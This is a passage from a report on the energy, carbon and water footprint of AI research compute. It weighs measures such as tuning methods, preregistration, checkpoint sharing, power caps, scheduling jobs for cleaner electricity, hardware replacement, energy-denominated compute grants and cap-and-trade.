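| Number of trials | Method A (scores 70, 72, 74, 84) | Method B (scores 76, 78, 79, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 79.6 |

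A paper that reported only the best scores would put A ahead of B by 84 to 80, but a reader who can run only one or two trials should choose B. Researchers can use the same calculation to see when further tuning no longer helps and they can stop.

The formula assumes random trials, but most researchers in some fields don't tune that way. Wegmeth and colleagues found that 31 of the 47 full papers at the 2023 recommender-systems conference used grid search, while only three used another technique such as random search. A 16-run grid over two settings tests only four values of each, whereas 16 random trials test 16 values of each for the same energy, which is an advantage if only one of the settings matters much. The results still depend on the range of values searched, and authors who found a good range through unreported trials will make their method appear to have needed less energy than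 it did.

### Whether using less compute costs recognition

Researchers will be reluctant to use less compute if larger experiments bring more recognition. Chen and colleagues tested whether they do in language processing by comparing each paper's hardware capacity (the number of GPUs times their peak speed) with its later citations. The main analysis covered 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported both the type and number of GPUs, and controlled for conference, year, topic, team size and number of institutions.

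Among papers on the same topic from the same year, those with ten times the hardware capacity ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Hardware explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in citation rank beyond what the other factors explained. The 20 per cent of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the reported capacity, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards.

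When Chen and colleagues ranked papers against a broader field, the advantage shrank to 1.3 points and could have been zero. When they modelled the raw number of citations instead, ten times the computing capacity was associated with 61 per cent more citations, probably because a few papers that used a lot of hardware are cited very often. Hao and colleagues also found that foundation-model papers with more computing capacity tended to get more citations.

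The results show an association, but the cause is uncertain because well-known groups may have both more GPUs and more readers. Hardware capacity also doesn't account for how long the GPUs ran. Chen and colleagues studied only published papers, so they would miss most of the advantage if extra GPUs mainly help a paper get accepted. An attendee's newsletter, mlhonk's *CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), reports that acceptance at CVPR correlated strongly with the number of GPUs in the compute forms. More GPUs may have let authors run more experiments, or groups with more GPUs may write better papers.

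A researcher who uses less compute probably loses few citations once a paper is published, but may lower the paper's chance of being accepted. Reviewers and conference organisers have more influence over acceptance than authors do.

### Registering large experiments in advance

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues want researchers to register large experiments before running them. Authors would publish their question, method and planned comparisons, and others could point out a flaw or an earlier study that answered the question. In a stricter form common in some other sciences, if a journal accepts the plan, it publishes the result whatever it is, which removes the incentive to keep tuning until the new method performs best. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on registration in 2021, but nobody seems to have measured how much compute the practice saves.

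In the Moshi logs, about 460 runs over nine months, or 13 per cent of the total, were longer than a GPU-month. That is about 12 a week, too many for outside review. Only 19 runs were longer than three GPU-years, about two a month, which is a more practical number to review. Those 19 used 30 per cent of the logged compute, so if review had prevented one in ten of them, it would have saved about 3 per cent of that compute.

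Much of Moshi's compute went to design and tuning, where each experiment depends on the last. Registering a plan for such work months ahead would slow it badly, and a company may not want to reveal its plans. Registration suits final comparisons and ablations better, because researchers can specify them once the design is fixed. For exploratory runs, a laboratory could get some of the benefit by writing a short internal note on what it expects each large run to show and when it will stop the run early.

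### Sharing checkpoints, logs and failures

When researchers publish their trained models and settings, other groups don't have to repeat the work. This can save a lot of energy in fields where every paper compares many methods. Wegmeth and colleagues describe a typical recommender-systems paper with 336 runs (seven models, three datasets and 16 settings). If one of the seven models is new and the best settings for the other six are already public, the researchers need 48 runs to tune their own model and 18 to run the others, or 66 in all. That cuts the energy for one pass through the experiments from 151 to about 30 kilowatt-hours.

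Settings reused from earlier papers have to come from the same data, prepared and divided in the same way, or the older methods will look worse than they are. An error in a published baseline (a method used for comparison) also passes into every paper that reuses it. Occasional independent checks would use much less energy than retuning every method for each paper. Among the 2023 papers examined, 62 per cent linked to their code, up from 3 per cent in 2013, though three of the 29 links led to empty or unreachable pages.

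Reusing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can reduce the energy an experiment uses. A researcher who wants to change only the last tenth of training can start from a public checkpoint and avoid repeating the first nine-tenths. The Allen Institute releases intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. Changes to a model's basic design still require training from the beginning.

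Failures are harder to share because researchers get little credit for them. NeurIPS introduced a category for negative results in its 2026 reviewing guidelines, but the result must be surprising and change how people think about an important question, so an ordinary report that a design didn't work would not qualify. Such reports could still keep other groups from trying the same design, and researchers can share them in a public log without peer review. Kyutai's logs are public, so other speech laboratories can see which directions its researchers dropped.

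Kyutai benefited from this kind of knowledge, since its text-to-speech module needed far less trial and error than the main model it was based on. Laboratories that publish their findings could give others some of the same benefit. But Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that open projects can also duplicate work, as many groups adapt the same model for similar purposes without knowing about each other.

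### Limits on compute and on papers

A contest can reward efficiency by limiting the compute each entrant can use. At NeurIPS in 2023, one contest required entrants to adapt an open language model within 24 hours on a single GPU. A full 24-hour run would use about 30 kilowatt-hours under the Olmo 3 parameters. The limit puts the work within reach of many university groups and forces entrants to find better methods instead of buying more hardware.

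A contest that limits only the final run does not limit the trial runs before it. If 100 teams each made 50 full-length trial runs of 24 GPU-hours, the trials would use 120,000 GPU-hours and the 100 final runs would use 2,400. The contest could even raise total energy use by attracting people who would otherwise have done less compute-intensive work. It would limit the total only if the organisers supplied all the compute and gave each team a fixed allowance that included its trials.

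A conference could apply the same idea to papers, with a track for projects that used, for example, no more than 1,000 GPU-hours from start to finish. Five hundred such papers would use at most 500,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what Moshi took. Reviewers in the track would have no reason to ask for larger experiments. The limit would be hard to enforce for researchers who own their GPUs, and it would favour authors who build on models that others trained. Groups planning larger projects would submit elsewhere, so the track would not limit the field's total compute.

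Some conferences already limit submissions per author, usually to protect reviewers, but fewer papers might also mean fewer experiments. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, calculated that output per AI faculty member has doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year. CVPR (2026) limits submissions per author, yet its total rose by 24 per cent to 16,092. A limit that affects only the most prolific authors does little to reduce the total when the number of authors is growing.

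A stricter limit would still not reduce energy use in laboratories whose GPUs are always busy, because authors would put the same computing time into fewer, larger papers. Those papers might be better, which would be a good reason for the limit. Cutting travel would be a more certain saving. Chen, Duan and colleagues estimate that first authors' flights to NeurIPS 2024 emitted 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 2.2 tonnes per first author. This is about three-quarters of the 2.9 tonnes estimated for all the computing behind a typical recommender-systems paper.

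### When AI agents run the experiments

Language models can now plan experiments, write the code and launch the runs with little supervision. In the Institute for Research Software's *Hidden Figures, Hidden Costs*, Kirsty Pringle describes how this removes a natural check on computing use. When code was slow to write, researchers planned before they ran anything. Now they can easily put large amounts of data through a model to see what happens, and each run feels minor to the person who starts it. Pringle notes that little data has been published on the effect.

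The same tools may need fewer experiments to reach an answer if they choose experiments better than a person would. If an agent needed only half the compute for the same result, a laboratory that used agents for all its projects would save energy only if it ran fewer than twice as many projects as before. It could easily exceed that number, because an agent can work overnight and a student can supervise several at once. A researcher who asks an agent for the highest possible score without setting a compute budget also gives it no reason to use less.

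The agent's own computing adds to the total. McGinness and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each input or output token. They suggest 50 billion active parameters for leading commercial models, a rough guess based on a comparable open model. An agent that handles 10 million tokens during a project, including text processed again at each step, would then need about 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would take about three hours and use roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours. This is negligible beside a project of thousands of GPU-hours, but more than the training energy of many small experiments, some of which use less than one kilowatt-hour.

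Agents are also easier to hold to a budget than people. A researcher can give each agent a fixed number of GPU-hours, count every trial against it, and have the agent record a prediction before each run. The records would provide the project's total compute, which most papers leave out. The budget would limit total energy as well as energy per result, as long as nobody starts another agent when the budget runs out.

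## What computing facilities can change

Researchers choose which experiments to run, but the operators of a computing facility decide where its machines are located, how much power each chip may draw, when jobs start and how long the hardware stays in service. Most of these decisions can lower the energy or carbon behind each GPU-hour. Operators also decide how to allocate computing time, which lets them limit the total energy or carbon.

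### Location

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would emit 750 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Sweden, about 8,930 in the United States and 14,737 in India. The GPUs needed 21.5 gigawatt-hours, so these estimates imply 35, 415 and 685 grams per kilowatt-hour respectively. Location can therefore make a roughly 20-fold difference to a facility's emissions, more than anything else the facility can change.

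Low-carbon electricity can use more water. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimated how much carbon the Moshi project would have emitted, and how much water it would have consumed, in other countries. Sweden and France have low-carbon grids because they rely on hydropower and nuclear power, which are among the most water-intensive sources. Poland burns coal and gas, so its electricity emits far more carbon but takes less water. Developing Moshi in Paris consumed about 19 million litres of water for 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is three times the figure for Olmo 3 in Texas, although French electricity emits only an eighth as much carbon. Anyone choosing between the two sites would also need to know how scarce water is near the power stations, since each litre matters more in a dry region.

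The carbon comparison assumes that a facility's choice of site changes how power stations run. Certificates like LUMI's may do little to cut total emissions, because other customers would have used the same hydropower. The same may be true of Alps, the hydropowered Swiss supercomputer that trained the Apertus models. A long-term contract that lets a developer build a new wind or solar farm adds clean electricity to the grid if the developer would not have built it anyway.

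New generation still may not match the facility's use hour by hour. Suppose a 5-megawatt machine that runs all year uses 44 gigawatt-hours, and its operator pays for a new solar farm that produces 44 gigawatt-hours over 3,000 sunny hours. The machine uses 15 gigawatt-hours directly from the farm and takes the other 29 from the grid at night and in bad weather, while the farm's surplus goes to other customers. Because the annual totals match, the operator could claim to run entirely on solar power. Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2024) point out in *Carbon Connect* that data centres with net-zero claims of this kind use carbon-intensive electricity in many hours of the year. The solar farm still reduces emissions to the extent that its output replaces fossil generation.

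The supply of new clean power is also limited. Lee and colleagues calculate that the largest data centres used 19 terawatt-hours more in 2021 than in 2020, equal to nearly half of the 44 terawatt-hours of new renewable supply in the United States that year. A research machine uses only a tiny part of that supply, but its operator should still check whether a power contract adds to it.

### Power caps

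A power cap is a setting that limits how many watts a chip can draw. The chip runs more slowly under a cap, but it can finish the same job on less energy because the last few per cent of speed take a disproportionate amount of power.

*Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) examined power caps at the MIT SuperCloud, an academic machine with about 450 Nvidia V100 GPUs. The centre capped its GPUs at 150 watts, 60 per cent of their rated power. The paper compared 19,676 capped jobs with more than 100,000 uncapped ones, pairing each job with the most similar one in the other group. Capped jobs drew 4.6 to 4.7 watts less per GPU, about 7 per cent of the average draw of 70 watts. The effect was small because three-quarters of all the jobs averaged less than 95 watts, well under the cap. Among jobs that kept their GPUs more than 70 per cent busy, capping saved 10 to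 12 watts.

Zhao and colleagues did not measure how the cap changed the running time or total energy of users' jobs. The evidence on both comes from benchmark runs, including an earlier test in which training the language model BERT at 60 per cent of rated power took 8.5 per cent longer and used 12.5 per cent less energy.

| Task | Cap per GPU (W) | Loss of speed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
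| Training BERT, earlier test | 150 | 8% | 12.5% |
| Training three kinds of model on V100s | 200 | under 5% | about 10–20% |
| Training three kinds of model on V100s | 100 | 30–40% | 40–60% |
| Generating text with a 65-billion-parameter model on A100s | 175 | 5–7% | 22–24% |
| Generating text with a 65-billion-parameter model on A100s | 150 | 15–22% | 33–35% |

The effect of a power cap depends on the set-up. BERT, one of the three models in the 200-watt test, used about 15 per cent less energy with almost no slowdown, a better result than the tighter cap gave in the earlier test. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, tried a range of caps on five generations of Nvidia cards. The best cap improved efficiency by only 4 to 5 per cent on the two newest generations, but they cite another test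 that found gains of up to 45 per cent on an H100. Operators therefore have to test caps on the chips and jobs they run.

These savings are probably for the GPUs alone. A slower job keeps fans, memory and network cards drawing power for longer. If they draw 0.74 times as much power as an uncapped GPU, as the server factor of 1.74 implies, the 12.5 per cent saving on BERT shrinks to about 4 per cent for the whole machine.

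On a full machine, however, a cap reduces total electricity use by more than it reduces the energy per job, because the machine has no spare hours in which to make up the lost work. The BERT figures imply that each GPU's average draw fell by 19 per cent. If the GPUs of a machine the size of Isambard-AI responded the same way and the rest of the equipment drew as much as before, the site would use about 11 per cent less electricity, a saving of about 5 gigawatt-hours a year, and do 8 per cent less work. Zhao and colleagues warn that on a machine with idle capacity, users who notice the slowdown may request more GPUs and cancel the saving.

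### Idle chips and slow software

GPUs on the MIT machine were busy for an average of 32 per cent of each job, and in a quarter of jobs they did almost nothing. Operators can warn users whose GPUs are idle, let several small jobs share a chip, or move work off the GPUs if it doesn't need them. On the Apertus project, Xu and colleagues ran the programs that scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning on a separate cluster of ordinary processors.

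Reinforcement learning is especially hard to run efficiently. The GPUs that updated the Olmo 3 models spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for other GPUs to generate practice answers. Morrison and colleagues report that generating a batch of answers took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, even though the developers let the two processes run independently. The developers also started new answers on each GPU as soon as short ones finished, which by their estimate avoided 54 per cent waste.

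For the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model, the generating and updating GPUs used the same number of GPU-hours, but the generating GPUs used 3,575 kilowatt-hours and the updating GPUs 768. Eliminating the updating GPUs entirely would have saved only 18 per cent of the energy. The larger benefit of assigning fewer GPUs to updating would be to free chips for other jobs, so the facility needs to buy fewer. If other users run jobs on the freed chips, the facility's electricity use rises.

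Large runs also lose time to restarts. Xu and colleagues found that training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was about 30 per cent slower overall than during steady running, because of start-up, saving and loading copies of the model, and stalls before failures. The logged stages took 1.5 million GPU-hours, so about 450,000 of them produced no progress. Some of this loss is unavoidable, but the centre's engineers reduced it by checking each server before a job began. They also fixed a network problem that had cut training speed to about a tenth on 256 servers. With four GPUs per server, that problem wasted roughly 900 GPU-hours every hour.

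Many users never adjust their software for speed. López-Rauhut and colleagues measured a server training an image classifier with PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models. Three settings together quadrupled the number of images it processed per joule. One stores some numbers with fewer digits, another translates the model into faster code, and the third speeds up a central step of the calculation. The comparison was with a program that used none of these settings, and many researchers already use at least one. The study did not check whether the settings change how long a model takes to learn.

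Default settings matter because some users keep them. In version 1.12, PyTorch's developers turned off a lower-precision mode by default to favour accuracy, and the software lost efficiency as a result. Earlier versions had been about 85 per cent more efficient at their default settings. A facility that supplies tested, up-to-date software with sensible settings can help all of its users at once, with no environmental impact beyond that of the staff's work.

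### Running jobs in cleaner hours

A training job can often wait a few hours for cleaner electricity. On the Danish grid, waiting could cut its emissions to a quarter of those at the peak. Lee and colleagues propose that operators set an hourly power budget based on the grid's carbon intensity and give users tokens to spend on power. When clean electricity is scarce, users who agree to postpone a job would earn extra tokens, and those who run it anyway would spend more. They offer this as a research agenda and have not measured its savings.

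Delaying jobs until the electricity is cleaner would probably cut emissions only modestly. Lee and colleagues note that earlier studies assumed jobs that can wait up to 24 hours use about 20 per cent of a data centre's power. If an operator moved all of these jobs from hours of average carbon intensity to hours with half that intensity, the facility's emissions from electricity would fall by 10 per cent.

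A research machine as busy as Isambard-AI cannot postpone a fifth of its work without leaving some undone. The operator could buy a quarter more chips and leave some idle when the grid's electricity is dirtiest. On a grid like Texas's, manufacturing the hardware is only about 3 per cent of a run's footprint, so the extra chips would add less than 1 per cent. On the French grid, manufacturing made up a third of Moshi's footprint, so a quarter more hardware would add about 8 per cent and cancel most of the saving from shifting work to cleaner hours.

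Operators could tighten power caps when grid electricity is dirtier and relax them when it is cleaner. Jobs would slow down instead of stopping, and operators could avoid buying extra hardware. Large training runs can also tolerate interruption. When another project needed the whole Alps supercomputer for about two weeks, the Apertus team continued training on nights and weekends, often at short notice.

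### When a new chip repays its manufacture

A more efficient chip saves electricity from its first day, but making it has already caused emissions. The time it takes to make up for them is:

payback time = manufacturing emissions ÷ (kilowatt-hours saved per year × carbon intensity)

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimated in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* that manufacturing emissions for Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024 rose from around 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per card to around 200 for recent models. They estimated 225 kilograms for an H100, while Nvidia estimated 164. The gap comes from memory, which they put at 176 kilograms and Nvidia at 68. Their model applies the same emission factors to every card, which they expect to understate the newest cards and overstate older ones. Their H100 figure is nevertheless above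 Nvidia's, so the model is more useful for the trend than for any single card.

Under the Olmo 3 parameters, an H100 training on the Texas grid causes another 225 kilograms of emissions in about three weeks. On a grid with Sweden's average carbon intensity, this takes five and a half months. Clean power at the data centre does not reduce emissions from making the chips. Lee and colleagues put carbon-free sources at 6 per cent of the electricity in Taiwan and South Korea, where most chips are made. They also attribute about a quarter of the industry's emissions to gases used in manufacturing, which cleaner electricity would not reduce.

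The local-training study by López-Rauhut and colleagues gives the clearest figures on when to upgrade. They modelled a German laboratory that bought a server with one GPU in 2019 and used it to train image classifiers from 2021 to 2026. They measured each card's energy use directly, then compared several policies for the same daily workload. The table gives total emissions over the six years, including those from manufacturing, for a laboratory that initially used its GPU 30 or 90 per cent of the time.

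| What the laboratory does | Starting at 30% use (kg CO₂e) | Starting at 90% use (kg CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old card, updates its software and switches the server off when idle | 1,956 | 3,872 |
| Keeps the old card but never updates PyTorch | 2,409 | 5,232 |
| Keeps the old card but leaves the server on | 3,213 | 4,490 |
| Buys a new card in 2021 | 1,958 | 3,373 |
| Buys new cards in 2021 and 2024 | 2,146 | 3,482 |
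| Buys a new server with each new card | 4,506 | 5,842 |

Manufacturing the 2021 card added 253 kilograms of emissions. At 30 per cent use, the card saved 251 kilograms of emissions from electricity over the six years, about as much as its manufacture had added. At 90 per cent use, it saved 752 kilograms and offset its manufacturing emissions in about two years. Manufacturing the 2024 card added 227 kilograms, and the card had saved only about half of that by the end of 2026. The calculation somewhat understates the benefit of this second upgrade, because it counts all of the manufacturing emissions within the study period even though the card could go on working for years. Replacing the whole server each time was much worse than either card upgrade, because the new processors, memory and casing added little efficiency for this kind of work.

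Whether replacing hardware reduces total carbon emissions depends on the carbon intensity of the grid. A card whose manufacture emitted 253 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent has to save about 760 kilowatt-hours on the Texas grid to offset those emissions, and about 5,600 at the Swedish average. Facilities with clean electricity therefore have good reason to keep their hardware longer, while those on coal-heavy grids can often justify replacing it sooner. Every upgrade in the study also increased metal depletion, by 10 per cent for one new card and by 266 per cent for two new servers. Manufacturing the hardware had more than a thousand times the estimated effect on water scarcity of running it, although López-Rauhut and colleagues present their manufacturing figures as rough orders of magnitude.

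How the laboratory used the extra speed affected emissions more than the upgrade itself. In Poland, fitting newer cards to a heavily used server cut emissions by up to 1.2 tonnes if the amount of work stayed the same. If the owners instead kept each new card busy 90 per cent of the time, emissions rose by 8.9 tonnes. In Germany, the increase was 4.7 tonnes.

Operators can also make their equipment last longer. According to Lee and colleagues, data centres typically replace whole racks of servers after three years, although the parts wear out and become outdated at different rates. They suggest designs that let operators replace only the GPUs, and a tamper-proof counter in each chip that records how heavily it has been used, so that buyers of second-hand hardware can judge its wear. Power caps may help too, since the capped jobs at MIT ran 2 to 2.6 degrees cooler. Zhao and colleagues expect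 cooler chips to fail less often but did not measure this.

### Shared and local machines

If eight research groups each own a GPU and use it 30 per cent of the time, together they have enough work for 2.4 GPUs. They could instead share a server with four GPUs, which would run at 60 per cent of capacity. Four fewer GPUs would have to be made, saving about 900 kilograms of manufacturing emissions by Morand and colleagues' figure for the H100. The groups would also need one server instead of eight, and in the German example, making each server caused far more emissions than making its GPU. They would sometimes have to queue, most often before conference deadlines, when they all need the machine at once.

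Sharing machines makes idle time easier to find and gives someone the job of reducing it, but it doesn't guarantee high utilisation, as the MIT figures show. A local machine has the advantage that its owner can switch it off. In the German study, the server drew 80 watts when idle and 0.2 watts when off, and leaving it on all the time raised the six-year footprint of a lightly used machine by 64 per cent. A shared cluster can also switch off idle servers, but users then have to wait for them to restart.

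A university does not need to scrap its existing local machines. They are good for debugging and small experiments, where efficiency matters less and immediate access helps. Large jobs are better run on a shared cluster, where the hardware is newer, the building usually wastes less electricity and a specialist can help when a run goes wrong. A university that adds a shared cluster but keeps all its old servers running around the clock will increase its footprint.

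### Granting energy instead of GPU-hours

Operators can set a fixed energy budget by granting researchers kilowatt-hours instead of GPU-hours. Researchers can still use efficiency gains to run more experiments, but total energy use stays constant.

Take a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours, the smallest British award, on a machine with the Olmo 3 parameters, where each GPU-hour of training uses 1.253 kilowatt-hours. The equivalent energy grant is:

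10,000 GPU-hours × 1.253 kWh = 12,530 kWh

This amounts to 4.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the Texas grid. Under the new grant, the number of hours the group gets depends on how much power its GPUs draw, instead of being fixed at 10,000. The table uses a constant 444 watts for the equipment around each GPU, before cooling and power losses. This slightly overstates the equipment's power use when the GPUs are doing little work.

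| What the GPUs are doing | Draw per GPU (W) | Energy per GPU-hour (kWh) | GPU-hours from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady training | 600 | 1.25 | 10,000 |
| Steady training under a power cap | 484 | 1.11 | 11,250 |
| Waiting for most of the time, like the Olmo 3 updaters | 175 | 0.74 | 16,900 |
| Reserved but idle | 100 | 0.65 | 19,200 |

The figures in the power-cap row hold if GPUs respond as they did in the BERT test, where a capped GPU did 8 per cent less work per hour. With a GPU-hour grant, a group that accepts a cap gets 8 per cent less work done. With an energy grant, its 11,250 capped hours do the work of about 10,400 uncapped ones, so it gets 4 per cent more done. Energy grants would therefore give users a small reason to accept caps, which GPU-hour grants discourage. An idle GPU would still use about half as much of the group's energy grant as a busy one, because the rest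 of the server is running.

Facilities could account for each project's energy use without much new equipment. The MIT centre's job scheduler already recorded the power draw of every GPU in use, ten times a second. Operators would also need to meter each server or agree on a fixed charge for the other components, and to decide who pays for energy lost when the machine fails. New users can't easily predict how many kilowatt-hours they will need, so a short trial allocation would help.

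Under a carbon budget, the same 4.2 tonnes would allow about 74,000 GPU-hours at Sweden's average carbon intensity, or about 62,000 if the budget also counted manufacturing emissions at Morrison and colleagues' rate. This rewards groups for choosing sites and hours with clean electricity, but it lets electricity use rise sevenfold, and some of that clean electricity might otherwise have replaced fossil power elsewhere. An energy budget prevents that rise but doesn't reward choosing a cleaner site. A facility that can't move could sensibly set its budget in kilowatt-hours and use carbon intensity only to decide when jobs run.

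On a machine that is always full, GPU-hour grants limit total electricity use, as an energy budget does, because the machine has a maximum power draw. The two methods differ when the facility expands. Britain plans to have 20 times its 2025 public computing capacity by 2030. If the energy efficiency of chips improves by 40 per cent a year, the same electricity would support 5.4 times the computing by then. An energy budget fixed at the 2025 level would limit researchers to that increase, and the government would have to justify any further growth as a decision to use more electricity.

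Funders could also attach conditions to large awards, though nobody seems to have tested this. Applicants could estimate their energy use, explain why a smaller experiment wouldn't answer the question, and test the code on a few GPUs before receiving the full allocation. The facility could hold back the last tenth of the allocation until the group publishes its total GPU-hours, including failed runs. These rules might not be worth the effort for a 10,000-GPU-hour award, but a 5 per cent saving on a million-GPU-hour award would be 50,000 GPU-hours.

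### Cap-and-trade

A tax on electricity would be simpler, but researchers would barely notice it at the rate economists have proposed for data centres. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a proposal for 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $650 on the 12,530 kilowatt-hours in the example. Renting 10,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each costs $25,000. Bornstein and Bedi object that a flat tax also penalises data centres that use clean electricity and encourages companies to move abroad.

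One alternative proposal is a trading system for commercial AI. In an ordinary cap-and-trade scheme, a government caps total pollution for the year and divides it into allowances. Each company must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to those that can't.

Under Bornstein and Bedi's version, a regulator would give allowances for electrical power, free of charge, to companies whose computing exceeds a threshold. The allowances would cover only inference, the running of finished models for customers. Each company would receive:

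allowances = its own computing × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power the regulator expects an efficient company to need per arithmetic operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can lower it for companies that use dirty electricity or broke the rules the year before. If a company needs 20 per cent less power per operation than the benchmark, its allowances cover 25 per cent more computing than the amount used to calculate them. It can do the extra computing or sell the surplus allowances. Companies can also save unused allowances for later years, and those that exceed their limit pay heavy penalties.

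Bornstein and Bedi support the proposal with a simple model. A company chooses an amount of computing x, and its error falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly more computing helps. Each operation costs a. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k + 1))

With the scheme, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so its best choice becomes

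x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to 7.1. In this model, a company does less computing whenever allowances have a price.

The number of allowances a company receives doesn't appear in the second formula. It affects the company's profit, but the price alone determines how much the company computes, so a tax of b per operation would have the same effect on computing. The model treats this price as given, but in a real market it depends on how scarce the allowances are, and under the proposed formula they may not be scarce. If every company doubled its computing, the regulator would eventually issue twice as many allowances. A company might even compute more this year to get a larger allocation later.

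The scheme would therefore limit the power used per operation but not the total, which a rebound could still raise. The allocation grows with the amount of computing, so a falling benchmark would not necessarily reduce total computing, although Bornstein and Bedi conclude that it would. They expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient. They also describe an older method, in which each company receives a shrinking fraction of its past emissions. That would cap the total among existing companies, but they consider it a weaker incentive to invest in efficiency.

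Bornstein and Bedi do not want to extend the scheme to research because they think a cap on all the computing used to develop AI would be harsh and unrealistic, and would damage advanced research. They expect academics and small companies to benefit because efficiency would become more valuable, but a university that serves no customers would receive no allowances to sell.

The allocation formula would also work badly for research. A steel company's allowances can depend on how many tonnes it makes, but a laboratory has no comparable unit of output. Counting papers would reward small, quick ones, and counting arithmetic operations would reward whoever computed most. The total-to-final ratio would not work either, because novel projects tend to need more trial runs. Reviewers would still have to judge each project on its merits.

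A national computing facility could fix its total electricity use for the year, have reviewers divide it among projects as allowances, and let groups save or transfer what they don't use. If groups could sell their allowances, richer groups would buy them, and the scheme would undo some of the access it was meant to protect. Returning unused kilowatt-hours to a common pool for groups on the waiting list would avoid this, and groups would have a reason to return them if doing so counted in their favour at their next application.

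A budget at one facility doesn't limit a group's total computing if the group can rent GPUs elsewhere. Funders could partly address this by counting the cloud credits and university cluster use that they fund against the same allowance. Groups with private money could still buy more, so a strict limit on public machines would most restrict researchers who have no other source of compute.
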